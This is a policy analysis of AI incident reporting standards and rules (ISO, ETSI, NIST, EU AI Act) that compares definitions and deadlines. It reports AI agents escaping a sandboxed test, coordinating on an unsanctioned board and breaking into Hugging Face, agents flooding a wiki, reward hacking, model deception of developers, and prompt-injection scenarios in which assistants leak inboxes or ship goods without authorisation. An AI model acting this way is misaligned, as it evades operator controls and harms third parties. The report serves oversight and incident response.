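The ISO draft defines an AI incident as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm". A note adds that this includes near misses, so the near miss with the blood thinner is an incident. The definition resembles the one in ISO 45001, the standard for health and safety at work, which also treats a near miss as a type of incident. Under ETSI's terms, the same event is a hazard, and a serious one because an overdose of a blood thinner can kill.

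On ETSI's form, the pharmacist gives the form's version, a title and a description, selects "direct cause" for the system's role and "AI system user" for her own, and links to a copy of the draft prescription. For severity she selects "serious hazard". The type of harm is also mandatory, so although there was no harm, she has to enter the kind that could have happened, "physical". Severity is then the only mandatory multiple-choice field that distinguishes her report from one about a poisoned patient. If she selected "incident", the word many people would use in ordinary speech, only a person reading her description could tell the difference.

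The ISO version may handle this similarly. If the drafters keep the OECD's severity values, as backward compatibility would suggest, the event will be an "AI incident" with a severity of "hazard". That contradicts the OECD's definitions, but a computer could still sort the event correctly.

Totals are hard to compare when standards define a hazard differently. Over a year, a hospital group might record 3 injuries, 30 near misses and 10 dangerous conditions that staff found before anything happened, such as an out-of-date drug list in the system. The OECD's definition of a hazard, which ETSI also uses, covers circumstances and risks as well as events. The ISO definition requires an event, so on an ordinary reading it excludes the ten conditions.

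| What the hospitals found | ISO draft | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 injuries | 3 incidents | 3 incidents |
| 30 near misses | 30 incidents | 30 hazards |
| 10 dangerous conditions | Probably not counted | 10 hazards |
| **Total incidents** | **33** | **3** |

If a newspaper compared this group with an identical one that used the other standard, one would appear eleven times as dangerous as the other.

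Either definition could work if everyone used it. The ISO definition is closer to those used by the AI Incident Database and in workplace safety, and it encourages organisations to treat a near miss as something that went wrong. The OECD definition makes it easier to see how many events caused harm, and companies may accept it more readily. McGregor argues that companies avoid written records of harm because opposing lawyers could use them in court. If he is right, some will be more willing to file a "hazard" than an "incident", even when the facts are the same.

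### Why safety and security users want different reports

While preparing Part 1, ETSI's committee found a "basic bifurcation" between the information people need for AI safety and the information they need for AI security. It also identified three groups of users: independent collectors of incident reports, governments that run national collections, and companies that deal with weaknesses in their own AI products.

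McGregor and Grosse (2025) explain the difference in *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*. Security staff have to decide whether to publicise a weakness. If attackers already know about it, a public warning does little extra damage and helps users protect themselves, but if hardly anyone knows, it is usually better to keep quiet until the supplier has a fix. Security staff therefore need to know how easily someone could exploit the weakness, how widely known it is, and whether other products share the faulty component. The OECD framework doesn't include any of this information.

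Suppose the wrong dose had come from an attacker who hid an instruction to the AI system in a patient's referral letter. The hospital's safety officer would still want to know how large the error was, who might have taken the drug and why the pharmacist's check worked. The security team would want to know the exact wording of the instruction and whether it worked at other hospitals with the same system.

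The existing fields don't reliably show whether an incident was an attack. Both the OECD's form and ETSI's offer "Overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single answer, so it covers both a doctor who trusted bad advice and a criminal who misused the system. Both forms also have an optional field about reproducing the incident. The details would help engineers, but in a public database they could also show attackers how to repeat it. ETSI's directory can mark a whole collection as "members only", but the form has no way to restrict a single field.

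Adding security questions to every report would cause the opposite problem. One of McGregor and Grosse's examples is a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, which led officials to fine an unrelated person. There was no attacker, so a form full of questions about one would be mostly blank. They worry that such questions would obscure the information that matters for accidents and violations of rights. Once the story is public, though, somebody could exploit the same error by deliberately printing a neighbour's number plate on a shirt. McGregor and Grosse therefore want a clear way to pass a safety report to security staff when it may reveal a weakness.

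They suggested either leaving security incidents out of the common format or adding fields that apply only to those incidents. ETSI plans to add such fields in Part 3, a "security container". Garris presents the ISO draft as complementing security frameworks such as CVE by describing the AI system and the harm. A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product whether or not the flaw has hurt anyone, so both kinds of record are needed. Most AI reporting schemes do not focus on security either, according to *Mind the Gap* (2024), by McGregor, Grosse and several colleagues.

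### Duplication or useful variety?

The directory in Part 1 of ETSI's work doesn't compete with the ISO draft, because it can point to reports in any format, including ISO's, and ISO has no equivalent. The security fields planned for Part 3 also meet a need that the ISO draft leaves to others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed reporting systems with different and even conflicting goals, so a single format would probably have suited some of them badly.

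Part 2 is harder to justify because it and ISO/IEC 25870 are both lists of fields for describing an AI incident. The best argument for it is speed. ETSI published 13 months after the OECD, whereas the ISO version will take 32 months if it meets its target. Organisations that want to exchange reports in 2026 can't use a standard that hasn't been published, and their experience with ETSI's could improve the ISO draft. But publishing early only helps if the form works, and ETSI's machine-readable version needs repairs first. Early users could also become locked in to ETSI's fields before ISO publishes.

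The differences between the two forms don't seem to come from different needs. SC 42 added its risk and management standards and its own definition of an incident, while ETSI added a cybersecurity directory and the wording of a European law. Some of these additions are useful, but neither the management standards nor the directory required the two bodies to classify near misses differently, SC 42 as incidents and ETSI as hazards.

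The proposal to ISO predicted fragmentation between countries, but the split came between two standards bodies. It is mild so far, since the two versions share most of the 29 original fields and should be much easier to combine than the two databases that shared six. A third format is also on the way. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that the Linux Foundation has asked for comments on an alliance's draft guidelines for sharing AI security incidents and near misses. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations.

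Converting a report from ETSI's form to ISO's would lose little of what the reporter wrote. Hazards that were events would become incidents, and the new ISO elements would be blank. The main loss would be dangerous conditions that involved no event, which someone would have to identify by hand.

Converting a report from ISO's form to ETSI's is riskier because it requires knowing whether anyone was harmed. If the ISO standard keeps the OECD's severity values and reporters use them carefully, software can determine this. Otherwise a person has to read each description and decide. Any ISO element without an ETSI equivalent would go under "additional information", where people could read it but software couldn't easily count it.

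A mandatory yes-or-no question about whether harm occurred would prevent most of this loss, and a shared incident number would deal with double counting. Both would be easy to add to the ISO version while it is still a working draft. ETSI can propose them through its liaison with SC 42.

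## What happens when AI incidents are handled as cybersecurity incidents?

A reporting form doesn't help much if a company has nobody to investigate the event. Many organisations already have a team that handles viruses, break-ins and stolen data, often using guidance that NIST first published in 1991. The US government has decided to extend this guidance to AI. This gives developers an established method and people who know how to use it, but also a definition of "incident" written mainly with attackers in mind.

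### From viruses to AI

When the internet had just over 500,000 host computers, NIST's SP 800-3, *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability (CSIRC)* (Wack, 1991), advised federal agencies on viruses and network break-ins. It recommends a central team, perhaps of only three people, that deals with emergencies and tries to prevent them in between, like a fire department. It defines an incident as an adverse event that could threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. In a payroll system, for example, an intruder could read other people's salaries (confidentiality), change them (integrity) or shut the system down on payday (availability).

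The three-part definition corrected earlier security work's focus on secrecy. Wack pointed out that this focus had left agencies poorly protected against viruses and worms that damage integrity and availability.

*Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Grance, Kent and Kim, 2004) was the first version of NIST's SP 800-61 and replaced SP 800-3. The 2012 revision defines an incident as a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of security policies, acceptable-use policies or standard security practices. One of its examples is a user who exposes sensitive information through a file-sharing service, so an incident doesn't have to involve an outsider.

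*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which is revision 3 and the current version, combines the two approaches. It takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal law. An event is an incident if, without lawful authority, it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or if it violates, or is about to violate, the law, security policies or procedures, or acceptable-use policies. An AI system could cause the second kind of incident with no attacker involved. But all seven examples in revision 3 describe something an attacker does, and the 2012 version's example of a careless user has been dropped.

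Revision 3 also spreads incident response across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations carry out all the time. These replace the old guide's cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that the cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually recovered within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

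Practitioners have been slow to follow. The programme for a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents (NIST, 2026) includes an abstract by the head of a response team at Amazon Web Services. He still credits SP 800-61 with a "proven four-phase lifecycle", although he thinks each phase needs rethinking for AI. Path dependence can apparently continue after a standard's text changes, because people keep using the version they learned.

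The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan in effect made this guidance the starting point for AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's call to add AI to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices". The quoted passages direct NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries, but don't mention specialists in areas such as medical or product safety.

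### Two kinds of AI incident

Raunak and Cihon, who both work at NIST, proposed two categories at the workshop. In one, the AI system is the target of an attack, such as model theft, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) or prompt injection (feeding the system malicious instructions, often hidden in material it reads). The working definition comes from a playbook by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It closely follows the part of revision 3's definition about confidentiality, integrity and availability, with the AI system as the thing at risk.

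CISA had earlier used a narrower definition in an exercise with more than 50 experts. According to SecurityWeek, that definition covered only incidents serious enough to disrupt the AI system's behaviour and require intervention. The working definition has no such threshold. This is an improvement because a thief can copy a model without disrupting anything.

In the other category, the AI system is the source of the harm. Its working definition closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI incident and requires actual harm. Examples include someone using a model to help make a bioweapon, a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. NIST may limit this category to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. That would probably exclude the harm to the bank customers whom the loan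 model wrongly rejected.

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that AI can also help an attacker by writing more convincing phishing emails or running a whole hacking campaign. Neither use meets the working definition of an attack on AI. Nelson asked what guidance would suit the victims when only the attacker uses AI, and which real incidents justify changing SP 800-61 at all. These are reasonable questions, because a company has to cancel a stolen password whether or not the attacker used AI to steal it.

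In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, took a broader view at the same workshop. Its slides use "AI incident" for both deliberate attacks and unintentional failures such as discrimination and user error.

### What the workshop found missing

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society took part in the workshop. NIST summarised the discussion in an internal report, NIST IR 8621. According to MeriTalk, the report warns that response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

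Security teams normally detect incidents by watching networks, devices and accounts, but ExecutiveGov reports that this may not reveal a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. For example, if an email assistant forwards a confidential file, the network record may look the same whether the assistant's owner or an attacker gave the instruction.

AI incidents are also harder to investigate. An AI system can give different answers under similar conditions, so a team may be unable to reproduce the failure. The records it needs may belong to the model's developer, a cloud provider or a reseller. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, a duty to notify customers of incidents and a commitment to preserve evidence. Keeping every prompt and output would help investigators, but those records can contain medical details, trade secrets and other sensitive material.

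Participants also asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. ISO/IEC 25870 and ETSI's specification offer formats, though they differ on near misses.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST may also update its guides to keeping logs (SP 800-92) and sharing information about threats (SP 800-150). None of this work has a deadline. If NIST runs short of time or staff, Part B looks easier to drop, because NIST has described it only as possible and it is further from the expertise of the people who maintain SP 800-61.

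### The October 2026 practices

NIST moved faster on AI agents that break out of tests. On 16 October 2026, five months after the workshop, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The document builds on revision 3 and groups the practices under the headings prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

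Its central term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. According to the National Law Review, the definition requires one or more agents to take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The policies can be implicit, so an operator doesn't have to foresee and forbid every unwanted action an agent might take.

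Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program in a test environment with no internet access. If the agent finds a way online to look up the answer, that is probably a control incident. If it writes a bad fix, it has failed at the task without compromising any control.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is therefore acting on instructions, and so is a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. This definition keeps hijacked agents out of studies of whether agents exceed their instructions, which is a separate problem that needs different remedies.

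A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent in the example had tried to get online and a firewall had stopped it, the attempt would probably qualify. Under Revision 3, an imminent threat to confidentiality is already an incident, so some events that a security team calls incidents would be near misses under the October terms.

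Reports can go to several places:

- **Affected parties:** the operator notifies anyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target.
- **CISA and law enforcement:** the operator makes whatever reports the law already requires.
- **NIST's AI centre and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center:** after any mandatory reports, the operator can voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses. These reports should explain the agents' unsanctioned actions as well as the damage.
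- **The public:** the operator shares details where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The reports to NIST and the NSA are closer to what the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls information sharing, an ongoing exchange for learning and prevention.

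The document is voluntary, but the National Law Review expects its definitions to influence contracts and insurance questionnaires and its practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care. A court in a negligence case could then use those practices much as it would a published standard.

Good reporting channels don't help if developers notice incidents late. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in the subject, but the lack of a reporting form is unlikely to explain delays this long.

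### Three events under the old and new definitions

Prompt injection is the easiest case for the old definition. Suppose an email assistant reads a message with hidden text telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and it does. Confidentiality has been lost without lawful authority, so this is an incident under SP 800-61 revision 3. It also fits NIST's category of attacks on AI. It is not a control incident, because the instruction came from an adversarial source. The Mitiga executive calls this exclusion a blind spot, but that seems too harsh because SP 800-61 already covers the event.

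The exclusion causes a practical problem because the team may not know at first why the assistant sent the emails. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article in which a security specialist makes this point. During an incident, investigators can usually see which account acted, what permissions it had and what it did, but not why. They may have to report a suspected control incident and reclassify it weeks later.

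Suppose a chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt himself, and he does. Nobody has stolen data, altered the model or interrupted the service. A lawyer might argue that the answer met the other part of revision 3's definition by breaking a law or company policy, but revision 3 is limited to cybersecurity events. The October definition covers significant actions that agents take outside their controls, and a reply in a conversation probably isn't one. Only NIST's category of harm from misuse or malfunction clearly covers the event, and any guidance for it would have to wait for Part B.

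The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is harder to classify. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and broke into the platform. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Lebanon24 described the attack as an attempt to get answers to problems the agents could not solve, while METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked.

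For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and it would have been one under the 1991 definition too. It could also count as an attack on AI if the agents put the models on the platform at risk. For OpenAI, the agents' escape presumably violated its security policies, so revision 3's wording covers it. But revision 3 offers little advice to an organisation whose own software is the attacker. The October definition fits much better, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and they got past the isolation meant to keep them within the test.

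Some agents may have joined only because another agent asked them to. If that agent was an adversarial source, the agents it asked might count as "instructed" when judged individually. The definition mostly avoids this problem by covering "one or more" agents, which lets an investigator treat the group as a whole.

| Event | SP 800-61 revision 3 | NIST: attack on AI | NIST: harm from AI | October 2026: control incident |
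|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that leaks an inbox | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful chatbot answer, no attacker | Probably not | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Only if it put AI systems at risk | Yes | Yes |

### Should security teams handle AI incidents?

The Hugging Face intrusion is good evidence for having existing security teams handle AI incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face could recognise and disclose the break-in without needing to know that the intruder was an AI system. A separate AI incident team might not have received the case until 20 July.

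Reuse also saves time. NIST went from a workshop to published practices in only five months because it could build on an existing guide, while the ISO reporting standard is still a draft. Companies can adopt the new material without replacing their procedures. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has already aligned its own framework for AI incidents with revision 3, an example of increasing returns that has been useful so far.

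The case against reusing cybersecurity processes for AI incidents is strongest when there is no attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) explains that security reports usually assume a malicious actor has exploited a weakness in a system and that the system's operator is the victim. Patching the weakness then usually makes the system safer. In the chatbot case, the victim is a user and the operator may be to blame. A security team that normally protects its employer from outsiders would have to document how its employer's product hurt a user. It would probably also need a clinician to judge whether the chatbot's answer contributed to the injury, and there might be no simple patch.

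Security teams can still help with such cases because they know how to preserve evidence, keep a timeline and contact the right people quickly. The danger comes from using the security definition to decide which cases deserve a response. A help-desk employee who checks a complaint about a harmful answer against the three security properties would find nothing wrong and might close it. NIST identified this gap before finishing its revision, so if it publishes Part A and abandons Part B, it will knowingly leave the gap open.

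### Japan's broader definition

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) also starts from SP 800-61, but it covers attacks and malfunctions in one document. It is meant to extend existing security procedures, not replace them. Like the speaker from Amazon Web Services, it still uses the four phases, and it attributes them to revision 3 even though that revision replaced them.

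The institute keeps revision 3's definition of a cybersecurity incident and separately defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour unexpectedly deviates from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or an organisation. This definition can cover all three events above. The institute notes that teams often detect an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident and learn that AI was involved only when they analyse the cause. A team using both definitions can therefore start work before it knows which one applies.

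One of the institute's fictional cases shows why this helps. A company's planning agent reads an external report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods at night without authorisation. The developer insists the model is working normally, the provider blames an unexpected command, and the company can't find the cause because it lacks the records. In another case, mislabelled training data leads a system to give a business partner the wrong instructions. NIST would probably put the night shipment in Part A and the mislabelled data in Part B, but the company needs much the same records for both.

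However, the definition is vague. A company that tolerates more risk will record fewer AI incidents than a competitor whose systems behave exactly the same way. A known, recurring error might not count as "unexpected". The definition is good enough for deciding whether to investigate, but a government couldn't use it to compare companies.

### Reporting flaws before they cause incidents

Cybersecurity also uses coordinated vulnerability disclosure to deal with weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone. A researcher privately tells the supplier about a weakness, and the supplier gets time to fix it before the details become public, often under a CVE number.

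*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed adapting this practice to flaws in general-purpose AI. It called for a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and a way to pass reports to every developer whose system may have the same flaw. Reaching every affected developer matters because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, whereas in ordinary disclosure the researcher may only have to contact one supplier.

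Their proposal covers more than security, so a researcher who found that a chatbot encouraged self-harm could report it even if no attacker was involved. The researcher could also report it before anyone was hurt, whereas NIST's working definition for harm from AI requires that harm has already occurred. Fixing the flaw may take longer than in ordinary software, because a model can still give the same advice in different words after a developer blocks one harmful answer. This also makes it harder to tell when the flaw is fixed and the researcher can publish.

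Disclosure would probably have done less to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents were in OpenAI's own test, and outside researchers could not observe them beforehand. Researchers could have looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face's defences, but OpenAI would not have learned from those weaknesses that its agents might leave the test.

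## What do AI incident-reporting rules take from medicine, aviation and finance?

Cybersecurity guidance mostly leaves reporting deadlines to legislation. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The table compares the main AI rules with the EU's medical device rules and two US rules on cyber incidents.

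| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Serious incident involving a device | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | National authority |
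| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority |
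| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State government |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Cyber incident that is material to investors | 4 business days | The public |

The Code of Practice also asks for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

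New York's law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Developers must report this even if it causes no harm, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

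The deadlines are hard to compare because they run from different events. The SEC's four days begin when a company decides that an incident is material, and the company must not delay that decision unreasonably. Article 73's deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. Suppose a company learns on 1 June that its system has seriously injured someone, then takes three weeks to decide that the incident is material. Its report would be due in late June under a rule like the SEC's, but by 16 June under Article 73. Article 73 lets the provider send an incomplete report first and a full one later (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

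### What Europe copied from medical devices

The clearest sign of copying from medicine is that Article 73 of the EU AI Act repeats a sentence from Article 89 of the Medical Device Regulation almost word for word, with "AI system" in place of the device. The original sentence requires a manufacturer to tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the device in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of an incident.

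The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also keeps the phrase "directly or indirectly" from the medical device rules. The OECD and ETSI both drew on the Act's definition, so the phrase now appears in at least two other AI documents.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also draws on guidance on medical devices. A footnote describes its list of serious health harms as "inspired by" that guidance. The list includes life-threatening illness, a longer hospital stay and harm to a foetus.

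The deadlines are weaker evidence of borrowing because the Act does not give a source for them. But both laws set deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days, reserve the shortest for the most widespread harm, and allow an incomplete first report. Since the same article also contains a copied sentence, coincidence seems very unlikely. The Code of Practice probably took the same three deadlines from Article 73, then added a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, which have no separate deadline in either law.

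The American reporting deadlines resemble older ones, but these periods are common enough that legislators could have chosen them independently. California's 15 days match the European period, and New York's 72 hours match the periods in the American cyber-incident law and the EU's data protection law.

The investigation rule suits AI fairly well. A hospital can set aside a faulty pump until an inspector arrives, but the provider of an online system may need to change it within the hour to protect other users. The rule allows this as long as the provider tells the authority first. The provider can also save an exact copy of the model, its settings and its logs, which isn't possible with a broken pump. The European Commission lists software updates, overwritten training data and changed log files among the alterations to consider, so providers have good reason to make such copies routinely.

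The Commission published this guidance as a draft in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. So the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

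### A product, a maker and a traceable injury

The medical-device rules work best when a physical product made by one company injures someone and the cause can be identified. Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient too much morphine. The pump has a serial number, and doctors can usually trace the injury to the dose. The hospital tells the manufacturer, which tests the pump and reports to the authority.

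An AI provider may be the only one able to notice a problem, because it holds the logs. A reporting deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident doesn't make the provider check them. The false tip to the Philadelphia police reportedly went undetected for 72 days, and a 15-day deadline of this kind would not have started until then.

The draft EU AI Act took its definition of a serious incident from medical device law, which includes near misses, but legislators removed them from the final Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a serious incident is one that "led, might have led or might lead" to death or other serious harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used nearly the same words, but the final Act covers only an incident or malfunction that "leads to" harm.

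As a result, the medical device rules and the AI Act can treat similar near misses in oddly different ways. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights and leaves other incidents to the device rules. If the software that suggested ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner counts as a medical device, its maker would probably have to report the error under those rules, even though a pharmacist caught it. But if an AI system at a waterworks added ten times the correct amount of chlorine and an operator stopped it in time, Article 73 of the Act would not require a report.

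Keeping the 2021 wording would have been a better way to limit the number of reports than leaving near misses out. The European Commission reasonably wants to keep authorities from receiving large numbers of reports that need no action. But the device rules already filter reports, since they only cover near misses that could have caused serious harm.

Some events are too dangerous for an authority to wait for proof of harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They propose the same approach for AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for stolen model weights and for loss of control. A developer can often see these events in its own systems but not the harm that follows elsewhere. The deception clause in California's law is the only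 current reporting trigger they found that clearly applies before anyone is hurt.

Three incidents involving OpenAI show how unclear the reporting threshold is. The AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

- **Hugging Face:** OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.
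- **DseWiki:** Between May and July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).
- **RubyGems:** A Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had been in contact about this security incident but had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

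A medical manufacturer has a fairly clear reason to report when someone dies or is hospitalized. When AI agents break into a website or fill it with messages, their provider has to decide whether the result counts as serious harm to property or breaks a law on fundamental rights, and careful lawyers could easily disagree about that.

### What counts as a cause?

Article 73 requires a causal link between the AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In draft guidance, the European Commission explains this with a "but for" test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link can be indirect, so a system still counts as a cause if it misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment.

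The test works well for the loan model in the first example. If the model had not wrongly rejected people from one district, the bank would have lent to them, and the guidance lists the exclusion of people from certain neighbourhoods as a reportable infringement. One wrongful rejection probably would not qualify, because the Commission wants to limit rights cases to significant interference on a large scale. The Act's definition doesn't contain this limit, so a provider that relies on the limit takes some legal risk. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition's vague and undefined terms.

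The test works less well when several systems act together. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft wrongly assumes a single system causes each incident. In Germany's fuel market, for example, pricing algorithms reacted to each other and raised prices without an explicit agreement.

Suppose ten AI systems from different providers each control part of a power grid. All ten react to the same false reading by disconnecting customers, and a man who depends on a home ventilator dies in the blackout. Eight disconnections were enough to cause the blackout, so it would still have happened if any one system had worked properly. Under a simple "but for" test, none of the ten providers would therefore be held responsible for his death.

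The draft refers to harm "in its concrete form", so a lawyer could argue that the blackout would have unfolded differently with only nine disconnections. Asking whether each system contributed to the harm would be simpler. All ten providers would then have to report, and the authority could compare their reports.

### Finance and harms spread across many people

Some AI harms have no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues tested an eight-part framework for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. In one case, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual fake images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues suggest each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the images together would rate 4 or 5.

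Another case concerned psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI's figures suggest that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused these risk factors, and nobody can tell in any one conversation whether the user would have become ill anyway. A rule applied to each conversation separately will therefore miss any effect on the whole population.

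One proposal is to assess AI incidents with the same root cause as a group, an idea taken from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on technology failures at banks and other financial firms. DORA requires firms to combine related incidents and sets measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or a cost above €100,000.

California's thresholds are much higher. A catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither threshold.

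Their framework escalated both the fake images and the psychological harm, which is encouraging, but they designed the framework and chose the cases themselves. They also report that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm on a scale with numerical descriptions. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended partly on judgement, and another team might judge differently.

Even grouping doesn't help much with harms that continue indefinitely. For these harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates only when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI provider could similarly report an unusual change in the rate or severity of harm.

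Suppose a chatbot company normally receives 20 complaints a week about answers that encourage self-harm. If the complaints arrive independently, the weekly number would usually vary by chance between about 11 and 29. A rise to 60 would be a strong sign that something had changed, perhaps after a model update, even if nobody could prove that the chatbot had harmed a particular user.

If a company had received 60 complaints a week from the start, a rule triggered by increases would not flag them, so regulators would also need to set an absolute limit. Companies would also have to count the same thing. OpenAI measures signs of mental illness, for example, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", and the two only partly overlap.

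Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but does not require them to report such trends. European legislators copied the medical rules for reporting individual injuries but left out trend reporting, which would have helped most with diffuse harm.

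### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

Airlines must report certain accidents, but American aviation also has a voluntary system for reporting smaller mistakes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1975 and has received more than two million reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules.

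NASA removes the reporter's identity, publishes the report in a public database, and shares lessons in a bulletin called *CALLBACK*. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA finds out another way. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

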